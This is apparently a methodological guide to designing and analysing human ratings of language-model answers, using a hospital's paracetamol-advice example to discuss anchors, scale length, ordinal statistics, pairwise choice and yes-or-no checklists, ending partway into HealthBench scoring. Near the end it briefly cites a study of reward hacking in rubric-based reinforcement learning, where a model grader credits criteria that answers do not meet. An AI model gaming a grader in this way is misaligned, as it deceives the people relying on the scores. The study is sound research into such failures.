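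On a bare scale, where 1 means "inaccurate" and 5 means "accurate", Ines gives the answer a 5 because every sentence is true. Karim gives it a 1 because it could put someone in hospital, and Jonas gives it a 3. None of them has misused the scale. The hospital's original anchors would rule out the 5, which requires that no warning is missing. But a 1 requires "an error" that could seriously hurt the patient, and the raters could still disagree about whether an omission is an error.

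A better version starts with a rule: imagine that the patient follows the answer exactly as written, and choose the lowest option that applies.

| Option | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement is correct and no important warning is missing |
| 4 | A small error or omission that would not change what the patient does |
| 3 | An error or missing warning that could change what the patient does, with mild and brief effects at worst |
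| 2 | An error or missing warning that could cause harm needing treatment |
| 1 | An error or missing warning that could cause death or lasting injury |

The paracetamol answer now gets a 1, since an overdose can be fatal. Ines might object that few patients would make that mistake, so the guideline also has to state how likely the harm must be. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, had experts rate safety by the worst *plausible* harm to someone who follows the answer. Raters can still disagree about what is plausible, and the easiest way to reduce that disagreement is to include the paracetamol answer and its score in the guideline as an example. Yang, Ko and Woo recommend example answers for every score level.

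On the anchored scale, the paracetamol answer gets the same score as one that recommends thirty tablets a day, so the score doesn't show whether the model has its facts wrong or just needs to add a warning. If the team needs to know, it should rate factual accuracy and safety separately, as Jha and colleagues did. The paracetamol answer would then get a 5 for facts and a 1 for safety. Another solution is to fail any answer flagged for a critical error, however high its average score, as *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) did in testing a maternal-health assistant that runs without an internet connection.

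Teams rarely foresee all the borderline cases. Elangovan and colleagues borrow an example from image labelling, where the question "Is there a dog in this image?" needs rules for wolves, partly visible dogs, and dogs that aren't real animals. As a remedy, they describe having people look for ambiguous cases, label a few of them, and add these to the instructions before the main labelling begins.

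Even detailed anchors don't guarantee agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), raters had a scoring rubric, a reference answer that deserved a 5, and 30 minutes of training. Two raters scored each answer on a five-point scale, and their scores differed by two or more points about 17% of the time. The researchers excluded those answers from the analysis, which probably left the easier cases.

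### How many options, and how to label them

The rating scales in the health-care review had between 3 and 12 points, most often five (24 of the 71 studies). Some studies reported that raters had trouble telling neighbouring options apart. This suggests using fewer options, but too few can hide real differences.

Most experiments on this question come from survey research. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) draws on 88 publications and cites estimates that a survey question's design explains 36% to 85% of the variation in measurement error. Findings on the number of options conflict. Most studies favour more than two, but some recommend five to seven, others seven to ten or even eleven, and a few found no difference.

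In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) gave 3,434 Taiwanese school students a questionnaire about their career interests, with answer formats ranging from five options to a continuous line. For interest in practical work, reliability rose from 0.63 with five options to 0.73 with seven and 0.84 with the continuous line. Across all types of interest, the gains in reliability slowed sharply after seven or eight options.

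This supports long scales in rating studies less than it might seem to. The students were describing themselves, and reliability here meant how well ten questions together distinguished one student from another. If a student always prefers extreme options, a finer scale may record that habit more precisely and make the student easier to distinguish. But when several people rate the same answer, such habits make their scores differ.

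In simulations by Yang, Sung and Chou, moving from three options to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 on an 11-item test with 200 people, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 on a 61-item test. By analogy, a hospital that compares models over hundreds of answers may lose little by using a short scale, while one that acts on the score of a single answer has more reason to use a finer one.

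An experiment on judging text is closer to the hospital's problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students' average scores were highly reliable on all three. The students agreed most with the models on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. But raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7, on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers more than the number of options.

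On short scales, ratings also crowd into the top option. *Designing questionnaires* reports a survey of hospital patients in which 80% chose the best of three labelled options for a question about nurses, but only 48% gave the nurses a 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap was much smaller, 73% against 67%, for the question whether they would return to the hospital, which had four labelled options. Ratings crowd in the same way when models are good. The answers in *Offline-First Quantized AI* averaged about 3.8 out of 4, while the single-rater ICC was 0.25 for correctness and 0.04 for safety. Those values are low partly because the clinicians differed in strictness and partly because the answers varied little. If most answers are good, the team should write anchors that separate good answers from very good ones, since extra options for terrible answers will go unused.

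Raters can shorten a scale by avoiding one of its options. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) studied spoken descriptions of video for blind viewers, and its Italian rater never gave five stars, even to descriptions written by people. Some raters will never use the top rating if it is defined as perfect.

When people confuse two options, rewording one may work better than removing it. *Development of the Patient Scale of the Patient and Observer Scar Assessment* describes a scar questionnaire whose developers replaced numbers with words because participants found words clearer. Some participants then struggled to tell "obviously" from "very", so the developers cut the scale to four options. Many people then wanted an option between "a little" and "very", so the final version has five options again, with "moderately" in place of "obviously".

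Most of the studies that DeCastellarnau reviewed found higher reliability when every option had a label, although two found the opposite. Another reason to label every option on an accuracy scale is that raters given labels only for 1 and 5 must each decide what 2, 3 and 4 mean.

The review also favours labels that name the quality itself, such as "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate", over "agree" and "disagree", because people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Higher numbers should go with more positive labels, an arrangement that two studies found more reliable. Jha and colleagues used 1 for the best answers, which makes mistakes more likely.

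### What the middle option means

A 3 out of 5 can mean that the answer is average, that the rater isn't sure, or that the criterion doesn't apply. *Extensible Prompts for Language Models on Zero-shot Language Style Customization* (2022) gave its middle score two of these meanings. On its scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, a 0.5 meant "somewhat relevant" when raters judged content, but meant that they were unsure when they judged style. An average style score of 0.5 could therefore come from a mix of clear successes and failures, or from raters who were unsure.

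People notice when a rating label doesn't fit their view. *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* reports that patients objected to a midpoint labelled "undecided" in German. One patient said he had a clear opinion, and others explained that some staff treated them well and some didn't. The researchers changed the label to "partly", and the problem did not come up again.

Leaving the midpoint unlabelled lets researchers choose its meaning afterwards. *Male Choice Hypothesis*, a critique of a series of psychology studies, describes five-point scales with labels only at the ends. The researcher it critiques counted every 3 as agreement, which inflated support for some of his claims.

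The hospital should define 3 as a level of accuracy and add separate options for "I can't judge this" and "not applicable". *ASHABot* (2024), which describes a chatbot for community health workers, similarly let a language model judging the chatbot's accuracy choose between two ratings or "NA" if the answer contained information that the reference answer lacked. Survey researchers are wary of "don't know" options because people may use them to avoid thinking, and DeCastellarnau found mixed evidence on whether they affect data quality. In a rating study, though, a pharmacist who admits they don't know a drug is more useful than one who picks 3. If many raters say they can't judge, the team has probably chosen the wrong raters.

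Another way to deal with the midpoint is to remove it by using an even number of options. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, a large survey, left it out because respondents may pick it to save effort, though the paper acknowledges that researchers disagree about this. *Defining major trauma* kept it, citing evidence that without a neutral option some people choose the nearest alternative but many leave the question blank.

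Much of the debate over odd and even numbers of options concerns scales with opposite ends, such as "satisfied" and "dissatisfied", and a neutral middle. Accuracy runs from none to full and has no neutral point, so a well-anchored 3 is just another level, and it hardly matters whether the number of options is odd or even. A length scale from "much too short" to "much too long" needs a midpoint because the middle is the best score. Without it, raters would have to criticise an answer of exactly the right length.

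### Criteria that combine several qualities

Jha and colleagues developed a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in India. Three medical experts rated 59 of its answers, but all three rated only 18 of them. The researchers calculated quadratic weighted kappa for each pair of experts and averaged the results.

| Criterion | Average weighted kappa | Range across pairs | Average distance from the other experts' mean, in points |
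|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Localization (language and cultural fit) | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Communication quality | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.19 | 0.41 |

Even the pair that agreed best on communication quality agreed less than the worst pair on correctness. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of tone, clarity and alarmism. Another likely cause is the definition of "communication quality", which combined readability, unexplained jargon, logical flow and conciseness in one score. Two experts could read a simple but rambling answer in the same way and still score it differently if one cared most about plain words and the other about brevity. The boundary between communication quality and localization was also unclear, because the paper's main text lists tone under communication quality but the detailed rubric mentions it only under localization.

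The study can't separate these explanations. Localization also combined two qualities, translation and cultural fit, yet agreement on it was much better. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, clarity had the highest ICC of the five criteria, at 0.31, so clinicians don't always agree least about how an answer reads. The experts in India were also closer than a kappa of 0.14 suggests, since their ratings differed on average by less than half a point on a three-point scale. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were so few answers, and each pair of experts had only 18 to 39 in common.

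Some criteria are hard for even one person to apply consistently. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, the same raters labelled some descriptions twice. Their labels for ungrammatical or awkward text matched fairly well, with kappas of 0.56 to 0.72, but kappa for "contextual gap" was only 0.04. That label seems to have been too vague, or the judgment too difficult, for raters to answer the same way twice.

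Combined criteria also make scores harder to use. The overall score in *Extensible Prompts for Language Models on Zero-shot Language Style Customization* was 0 if a text was irrelevant or in the wrong style, so a developer can't tell from a 0 which fault to fix.

One remedy is to split the criterion, sometimes into yes-or-no checks, but splitting can go too far. Jha and colleagues began with four broad criteria and found that experts' comments often didn't fit any of them. They expanded the list to 13, plus a fourteenth for systems that looked up documents, and used it for a language-model judge. Many of the new criteria overlapped, which made scores inconsistent and disagreements hard to interpret. The final version for experts had eight criteria.

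Two of those eight had no scale. For refusals, experts chose from categories such as "correctly triaged an emergency" and "should have refused but did not". These are different kinds of behaviour, so putting them on a scale from 1 to 5 would have hidden which mistake the chatbot made.

### Who can judge what

A clear definition doesn't help if the raters can't observe the quality it describes. Yang, Ko and Woo found studies in which clinicians rated how comprehensible, empathetic or suitable for patients an answer was. They warn that such mismatches between raters and criteria can make ratings less consistent and less valid. The experts in the pregnancy study similarly had to judge whether people of average literacy could read the answers.

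Clinicians can be useful judges of clarity because they explain things to patients every day and can spot an ambiguous instruction that a patient would misread without noticing. But they also know medical terms that many patients don't. Three doctors could all agree that "avoid in hepatic impairment" is clear, even though many patients would not know that it refers to their liver. Of the 71 studies in the review, only nine used panels that mixed clinicians with other people.

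Patients are the right judges of empathy, because what matters is how the answer feels to them. They are poor judges of safety, because they won't notice when an answer omits a warning they have never heard of. Clarity is harder to assign, because an answer can feel clear to patients who have not understood it. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu.

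The hospital could therefore have pharmacists rate accuracy and safety, have patients rate empathy, and test clarity by asking patients what they would do next. After reading the paracetamol answer, a patient might give it 5 out of 5 for clarity and then say they would take two tablets and a hot flu drink.

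## Treating Likert ratings as numbers

Most teams average their ratings, as the hospital did to get 3.58 for Model A and 4.25 for Model B. Averaging treats each rating as a quantity, but a Likert rating is only a choice from an ordered list.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that a Likert scale is strictly a collection of questions, called Likert items, though researchers often use the term for a single 1-to-5 question. Ten five-point items on the same criterion give totals from 10 to 50, which is a fairly fine measure. Most studies of model answers use only one item per criterion, so each rating can take only five or seven values.

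The options on an item are ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3 by an unknown amount. Averaging needs interval data, in which every step is the same size, as with degrees on a thermometer. On the hospital's anchored scale, the step from 1 to 2 separates possible death from treatable harm, and the step from 4 to 5 separates a trivial slip from none. The mean, quadratic weighted kappa and the ICC all treat these two steps as equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of 38 papers on generated text that used Likert ratings. Thirty-one treated the ratings as interval data, and only one gave a reason.

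### Equal means, unequal risks

Suppose the hospital tests two more models on 100 questions each, using its anchored accuracy scale.

| Rating | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 answers | 60 answers |
| 4 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The means are identical, but 20 of Model D's answers could harm a patient enough to require treatment or worse, while none of Model C's could. A paper that reports only the means leaves out the difference that matters most to the hospital.

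The tie itself depends on numbering the options 1 to 5. Any other rising numbers would keep the same order.

| Values for the five options, worst to best | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

The winner depends on which numbers a team assigns to the same ratings. A team that worries most about dangerous answers would prefer the middle row, where Model C wins. A team that values flawless answers far above good ones would prefer the bottom row, where Model D wins.

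Renumbering can't change the winner if the winner has no more ratings than the other model at or below each option, a condition called stochastic dominance. Model D has more ratings than Model C at or below 1, 2 and 3, but Model C has more at or below 4 (80 against 40), so neither model dominates. In the hospital's original table of 24 ratings, Model A has at least as many ratings as Model B at or below every option, so Model B stays ahead under any renumbering.

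Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages. In one invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". The students have the higher mean, 3.62 against 2.75, but 30 Marines and only 20 students answer "always". Rank-based tests, the usual advice for ordinal data, don't help, because they also reduce each group to a typical value.

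### False alarms, misses and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". Every article they found that analysed ordinal data treated it as metric, meaning as measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke then showed that this can show a difference where none exists (a false alarm), hide a real one (a miss), or put two groups in the wrong order (a reversal).

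All three errors can occur even when the options are evenly spaced. Suppose raters sense an answer's quality on a continuous scale and round it to the nearest option from 1 to 5. Some answers have a quality above 5 but still get a 5. If the quality of each model's answers follows a bell curve, the mean ratings are as follows.

| Model | Average quality | Spread (standard deviation) | Mean rating |
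|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| F | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.97 |
| G | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 |
| H | 5.6 | 2.0 | 4.48 |

Models E and F have the same average quality, but their mean ratings differ by half a point, so comparing the means gives a false alarm. Model H is better than Model E on average but gets the same mean rating, which is a miss. Model G is also better than Model E on average but gets a lower mean rating, which reverses their order. An erratic model loses points for its bad answers, but its best answers can't score above 5. The central graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows the same pattern, in which mean ratings depend on the spread of the underlying values as well as their average.

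This kind of reversal is a mistake only if the hospital wants to know which model is better on average. About 11% of Model G's answers would get a 1 or a 2, and almost none of Model E's would, so a hospital that wants to avoid harm could sensibly pick Model E despite its lower average quality. A team with that goal should compare the shares of bad answers directly.

Reversals also occur in real ratings. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, compares viewers' ratings of two films. One film's mean was significantly higher in a t-test but significantly lower in an ordinal analysis. According to the slides, the example is cherry-picked and nobody knows how often such conflicts occur.

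Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that rounding alone can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a rater rounds any fractional quality up to the next whole number. If every answer from one model has a quality of 3.1, they all get a 4. If half of another model's answers have a quality of 3.0 and half have 3.9, they get 3s and 4s. The second model is better on average (3.45 against 3.1) but gets a lower mean rating (3.5 against 4). This rounding can shift the gap between two means by at most one point, so it can reverse only close comparisons, but many comparisons between models are close.

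### Ordered-probit analysis

Liddell and Kruschke recommend the ordered-probit model, which assumes that each rating comes from an unseen continuous quantity, such as the quality the rater perceives, and that thresholds divide this quantity into the scale's options. The model estimates where the thresholds lie and doesn't assume that they are evenly spaced. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain it in a tutorial for psychologists.

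The thresholds can be worked out almost by hand. *Ordinal Models* uses 1,160 festivalgoers' ratings of their mood on a six-point item.

| Mood rating | People | Share at or below this rating | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.4% | −2.63 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.3% | −2.23 |
| 3 | 23 | 3.3% | −1.84 |
| 4 | 151 | 16.3% | −0.98 |
| 5 | 661 | 73.3% | 0.62 |
| 6 | 310 | 100% | none |

The first step is to count the ratings and add up their shares, starting from the lowest rating. The second is to find the point on a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has each cumulative share to its left. For example, 16.3% of the ratings are 4 or lower, and 16.3% of the curve lies to the left of −0.98, so −0.98 is the threshold between a 4 and a 5. The options have very different widths, with a 5 covering 1.60 standard deviations of mood and a 3 covering 0.39.

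Comparing two groups means estimating how far one group's curve has shifted along the same thresholds:

probability of option k = Φ(upper threshold of k − shift) − Φ(lower threshold of k − shift)

Here Φ gives the share of the bell curve to the left of a point. With thresholds at −1 and 1 and no shift, the probability of the option between them is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. For the festival data, software estimated the thresholds and the shift together. People who had taken hallucinogens in the previous 24 hours had moods 0.39 standard deviations higher than the others. With the top threshold at 0.69, the model predicts that 24.5% of those who had not taken hallucinogens and 38.2% of those who had would choose a 6. The actual shares were 24.8% and 37.0%, so one shift describes this part of the data well.

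To compare language models, a team replaces the two groups of people with two models, and the shift is then the difference in quality. The team should also let each model have its own spread. The simplest version gives every group the same spread, so it would miss the difference between Models E and F. Further terms can account for hard questions and severe raters.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested whether this extra work is worthwhile for generated text. They fitted ordinal models to existing human ratings, used them to simulate new studies with a known difference between two systems, and counted how often each analysis detected it. The ordinal analysis always detected the difference more often, especially when ratings were noisy and the difference was small. With 50 texts, it did so about as often as the analysis that treated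 ratings as numbers did with 100.

That advantage may be smaller in real studies. The simulated ratings came from an ordered-probit model, so the ordinal analysis's assumptions were correct by design. Real quality may not follow a bell curve, and thresholds are hard to estimate well when raters rarely use an option. The hospital's 24 ratings, none of them a 1, are far too few for such a model.

### When averaging is good enough

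Some researchers defend averaging Likert ratings. Jones (2021) cites a 1983 paper by Johnson and Creech to support the view that averaging usually does little harm with five or more options, but also warns of serious errors that later work found. Schnuerch and colleagues name Geoff Norman, who published a defence of using ordinary statistical tests on Likert data in 2010.

Evidence also suggests that average ratings are stable. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, had 60 people rate the coherence of news summaries on a seven-point scale. The raters agreed poorly about individual summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. But when the researchers split the ratings into halves that shared neither raters nor articles, the average scores of the five summary sources correlated at 0.96 between the halves. Separate raters who ranked the summaries put the five sources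 in a compatible order. Repeating the study would therefore probably produce much the same order, although this stability doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal.

Average ratings are safe for choosing between two models when one dominates the other. They are usually safe when the models have similar spreads, most ratings are away from the ends of the scale, and the gap is large. They are also defensible when a team has decided that every step on the scale is worth the same to it, since the mean then reflects the team's values. A 0.1-point difference between a model whose ratings vary little and one whose ratings vary widely meets none of these conditions.

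Liddell and Kruschke found that asking raters about several similar items and averaging the results neither solved these problems nor reduced them. Bürkner and Vuorre add that researchers often have to fit an ordinal model to learn whether the simpler analysis is adequate, so they may as well report the ordinal one. At a minimum, a team can publish how many answers got each rating. Readers can then check for dominance, try other numberings and see the share of bad answers.

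### Ratings at the top of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when so many answers get the top rating that the scale can no longer distinguish good answers from better ones. Steen and Markert found one when they asked raters to score repetition in summaries. Most of the summaries had little repetition, so most ratings were a 7, and the raters struggled to tell the systems apart.

Adding raters won't recover differences in quality that the scale can't record. If 95 of 100 answers from each of two models get a 5 on a five-point scale, the difference between the mean ratings depends entirely on the other five answers from each model, and a team would learn more by reading those ten answers. An ordered-probit model doesn't fully solve this problem, because it relies on an assumed bell curve to estimate how quality varies among answers with the same rating.

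A better remedy is to ask harder questions. Elangovan and colleagues point out that most models score well on an easy test set, which can hide their weaknesses and any improvement between versions. The hospital could replace some of its questions about flu with questions about patients who take six medicines and have failing kidneys.

### Adding up unlike criteria

Many papers average the ratings for each criterion into an overall score, which weights the criteria equally whether or not anyone intended that. An answer rated 5 for accuracy and 3 for empathy gets the same overall score as one rated 3 for accuracy and 5 for empathy, but a hospital would not regard them as equally good.

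In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had five people rate texts by two older models, Llama 2 and Luminous, on five-point scales.

| | Llama 2 | Luminous |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 2.82 | 2.44 |
| Comprehensibility | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Equal weights | 2.89 | 2.81 |
| Comprehensibility counts double | 2.91 | 2.93 |

Llama 2 ranks first if both qualities have equal weight, but Luminous does if comprehensibility has twice the weight. Qualities with equal weights may still affect the ranking unequally. If every model scores about 4.5 for clarity but accuracy scores range from 2 to 5, accuracy will almost entirely determine the ranking.

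Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking raters for an overall judgment as well as separate ones, so that raters weigh the qualities themselves. This works for stories, where the aim is to learn what readers prefer. For medical answers, the hospital should set the weights, or a minimum score for safety, before it sees any results. Otherwise each rater will apply their own weights, and a dangerous answer may score well because it is charming.

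### Many ratings from a few people

The usual significance tests assume that ratings are independent. In most studies, though, one person rates many answers and several people rate the same answer. If a rater comparing two models likes the style of one, she will like it on every question, so her hundredth rating adds little to what her first fifty showed about how raters in general see the models.

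In the hospital's small table, a paired t-test that treats the 12 pairs of ratings as independent finds Model B significantly better (p ≈ 0.01). But those pairs come from only four questions and three raters. If the team averages the three raters' scores for each question and tests the four differences, p rises to about 0.16. If it averages over the questions and tests the three raters' differences, p is about 0.06. Neither p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

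Steen and Markert measured the effect in simulations based on their summary ratings. They made all the simulated systems equally good, so a test at the 5% level should have given a significant result in about 5% of trials. With 100 articles, three ratings per summary and only three raters in total, the usual tests gave a significant result in about 40% of trials. With 60 raters, the rate was about 8%.

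They suggest two solutions. One is a mixed-effects model, which lets raters differ in severity and in which system they prefer, and lets systems do better on some articles than others. The other is to divide raters and articles into separate blocks, average the ratings within each block, and run a simple test on the averages.

They also found that, for the same number of ratings, giving each rater different articles produced more reliable system scores and detected differences more often than having several people rate each summary. The hospital would still want all its raters to rate some of the same answers, since it can't measure agreement otherwise.

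### Choosing instead of rating

Since the trouble comes from turning options into numbers, some researchers ask raters to choose between answers. In pairwise choice, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, so severity has no effect. A statistical model then converts the wins into a strength for each language model. In the common Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

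Pairwise choice doesn't record how bad the losing answer was. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that a system can win more than half its comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Model D is an example. If its good and bad answers were spread randomly across the questions, it would beat Model C on 51% of them, tie on 22% and lose on 27%, even though 15% of its answers could kill or permanently injure someone. Pairwise choice also can't show whether either answer is fit for patients.

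The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six for four answers to 28 for eight. In best-worst choice, a rater instead sees several answers at once, often four, and picks the best and the worst. With four answers, those two picks give the order within five of the six pairs. An answer's score is how many times it was picked as best minus how many times it was picked as worst.

Ranking can be more or less reliable than rating, depending on the quality being judged. When Steen and Markert had people judge summaries, alpha for coherence was 0.43 with rankings and 0.22 with ratings, but alpha for repetition was 0.18 with rankings and 0.27 with ratings. The rankings didn't allow ties, so people had to put summaries in order even when none of them was repetitive.

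The annual machine translation competition ranked systems by comparing their outputs until 2016, when the organisers tried ratings from 0 to 100. The two methods put the systems in much the same order, but ratings also show how good a translation is, so the competition went back to rating in 2017.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking about whole systems instead. They had 90 people read five stories from each of four sizes of GPT-3 and from human writers, then estimate the chance that one source was a better writer than another. They expected each model to beat the next smaller one, and people to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The estimates matched all five expectations, while ordinary five-point ratings matched two. The ratings did put the four models in the expected order, but two of the three gaps were too small to be significant. The comparison depends on the expectations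 being right, and the new method doesn't measure how much better one system is.

### The Fraunhofer comparison

Popp and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, compared four formats on the same texts. Four models answered a question about why the institute runs listening tests, using a paragraph from its internal website. From each model's 20 answers, the researchers selected a good one and a bad one. Twenty people then judged the eight texts, five with each format:

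- ratings from 1 to 5;
- yes-or-no agreement that a text met a criterion, with an "I don't know" option;
- best-worst choice among four texts;
- pairwise choice.

| Format | Minutes per person | Cost per person | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Luminous | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 1 to 5 | 26 | €5.29 | 3.94 | 2.89 | 2.81 | 2.72 |
| Yes or no | 33 | €6.52 | 77 | 53 | 51 | 46 |
| Best-worst | 38 | €7.65 | 44 | −15 | −23 | −6 |
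| Pairwise | 61 | €12.28 | 333 | 226 | 249 | 215 |

The formats use different scales, so only the order within each row is comparable. GPT-4 came first with every format. Llama 2 was second with ratings and yes-or-no answers, Luminous with pairwise choice, and Mistral with best-worst choice. Popp and colleagues write that Mistral was always last, but their own best-worst scores contradict this. They also give two best-worst totals for Luminous, −23 and −13. The scores for its individual texts add up to −23.

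We can't conclude that the format changed the order, because each format had its own five people and differences between the groups could explain the shifts. Some gaps were also tiny, such as the 0.08 points between Llama 2 and Luminous in the ratings. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between models.

Even GPT-4's win depended on how much weight the researchers gave bad answers when they combined the texts, as with Models C and D. GPT-4's bad answer was still quite good, while Luminous's consisted of little more than the letters A to E. If only the good answers had counted, GPT-4 would have come last with three of the four formats and third with yes-or-no answers.

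The times are more useful, but they aren't directly comparable because best-worst raters judged only two criteria and the others judged ten. With the same number of criteria, best-worst choice would have taken far longer. Three of the five people who made pairwise choices found the work tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed the texts. Two of the five who gave yes-or-no answers wanted an option such as "partly true".

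The paper also estimates that a full comparison of the four models would cost €169 with ratings and about €2,200 to €3,700 with the other formats. Most of the gap arises because ratings would require 32 people and the other formats at least 285. Those headcounts are very uncertain because the researchers based them on differences observed in groups of five, so the study doesn't show that ratings are ten times cheaper. Ratings still look like a reasonable default for a hospital that needs to know how good the answers are as well as which are better.

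### Does a longer scale help?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, such as 0 to 100, because they avoid coarse rounding. Li and colleagues' experiment with 12 students and six language models gives some evidence on whether the range itself matters. The table shows ICCs for absolute agreement. Those for people and for LLM judges apply to the average rating of each whole panel.

| Range | Among people | Among LLM judges | Between the two panels' averages |
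|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

For people, the range made little difference to reliability. The ICC for a single student, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, was about 0.65 on the 0–5 range, 0.57 on 0–10 and 0.63 on 0–100. The longest range was therefore no more reliable than the shortest, at least when students could use fractions on all three. The task mattered more. On the 0–5 range, the panel's ICC was 0.98 for judging whether two sentences meant the same thing and 0.88 for judging truthfulness.

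LLM judges were as reliable as people overall, but less reliable on open-ended answers and summaries. On the 0–5 range, the LLM panel's ICC was 0.63 for open-ended answers and 0.57 for summaries, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 for people. Changing the range also changed the LLM judges' relative scores for these texts, but hardly changed them for sentence similarity.

Human raters and LLM judges agreed most closely on a 0–5 scale overall, but on a 0–10 scale for open-ended answers and a 0–100 scale for sentence similarity. A team that wants to use an LLM judge should therefore test different scales on its own kind of answers. The scale that works best for the judge may not make the team's human raters more reliable.

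## Checklists, yes-or-no criteria and sentence-level rating

Papers on rating use "checklist" for different kinds of document. Tam and colleagues mean a sheet that lists the options raters can choose for a criterion and explains each one, so the hospital's table of anchors for accuracy would count. Other researchers mean a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as "says that the drug can cause birth defects", which raters mark as met or not met. A checklist can also be a form that authors fill in about their own study, which helps readers judge the paper but isn't used to rate answers.

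Few of the studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed reported the scoring sheet their raters used. Even with a good sheet, readers can't tell from a score of 3 what was wrong with the answer. With yes-or-no criteria they can, but someone usually has to write a new list for each question.

### From one rating to six checks

A patient asked a health app whether Accutane, an acne drug, is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she got pregnant. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) print a physician's answer to these questions and a longer one from the language model Llama 3.1.

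Suppose the hospital's raters score both answers for completeness, where 5 means nothing important is missing. Ines, Jonas and Karim give the physician's answer 4, 4 and 3, and Llama's answer 5, 4 and 4. Llama's answer averages 4.33 and the physician's 3.67, but a developer can't tell from these scores what either answer left out.

The team could write six yes-or-no criteria instead.

| Criterion | Physician | Llama 3.1 |
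|---|---|---|
| Says that Accutane is not an antibiotic | Yes | Yes |
| Says that it can cause severe birth defects | Yes | Yes |
| Says that a patient needs a negative pregnancy test before starting | Yes | No |
| Says to use two forms of birth control during treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Tells a patient who becomes pregnant to stop taking it immediately | No | Yes |
| Says to avoid pregnancy for a month after the last dose | No | No |
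| Criteria met | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The answers now tie, and readers can see what each one left out. The physician's answer left out the most urgent instruction for someone who becomes pregnant during treatment. Llama's answer left out the test before treatment, and both left out the month after treatment. A developer can fix these gaps, and another rater can check each verdict against the text.

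The team also loses information. The physician's answer gets no credit for telling patients who were already pregnant to speak to their healthcare provider, though that might well lead them to stop the drug. Nothing outside the list affects the score. Llama's answer adds that a doctor may discuss ending the pregnancy, which could be useful or needlessly alarming, and a rater judging the whole answer could take that into account.

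Raters have to interpret even a yes-or-no criterion. Llama's answer includes "regular pregnancy tests", so one rater might assume that the first test comes before treatment, while another might require this to be written in the answer. The guideline should include a rule for such cases, for example that raters count only what is explicitly written.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a language model marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all disagreed. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the model gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point or a mention of the general topic. Human raters may make these mistakes in different proportions, but a team can guard against all of them by limiting each criterion to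 one requirement and stating exactly what meets it.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 yes-or-no criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Half the conversations have 11 or more criteria. The usual grader is a language model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI checked against physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians who judged the same criterion for the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

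Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the answer should do, and negative points penalise something it should not do:

score = points from all criteria met, positive and negative ÷ total positive points available

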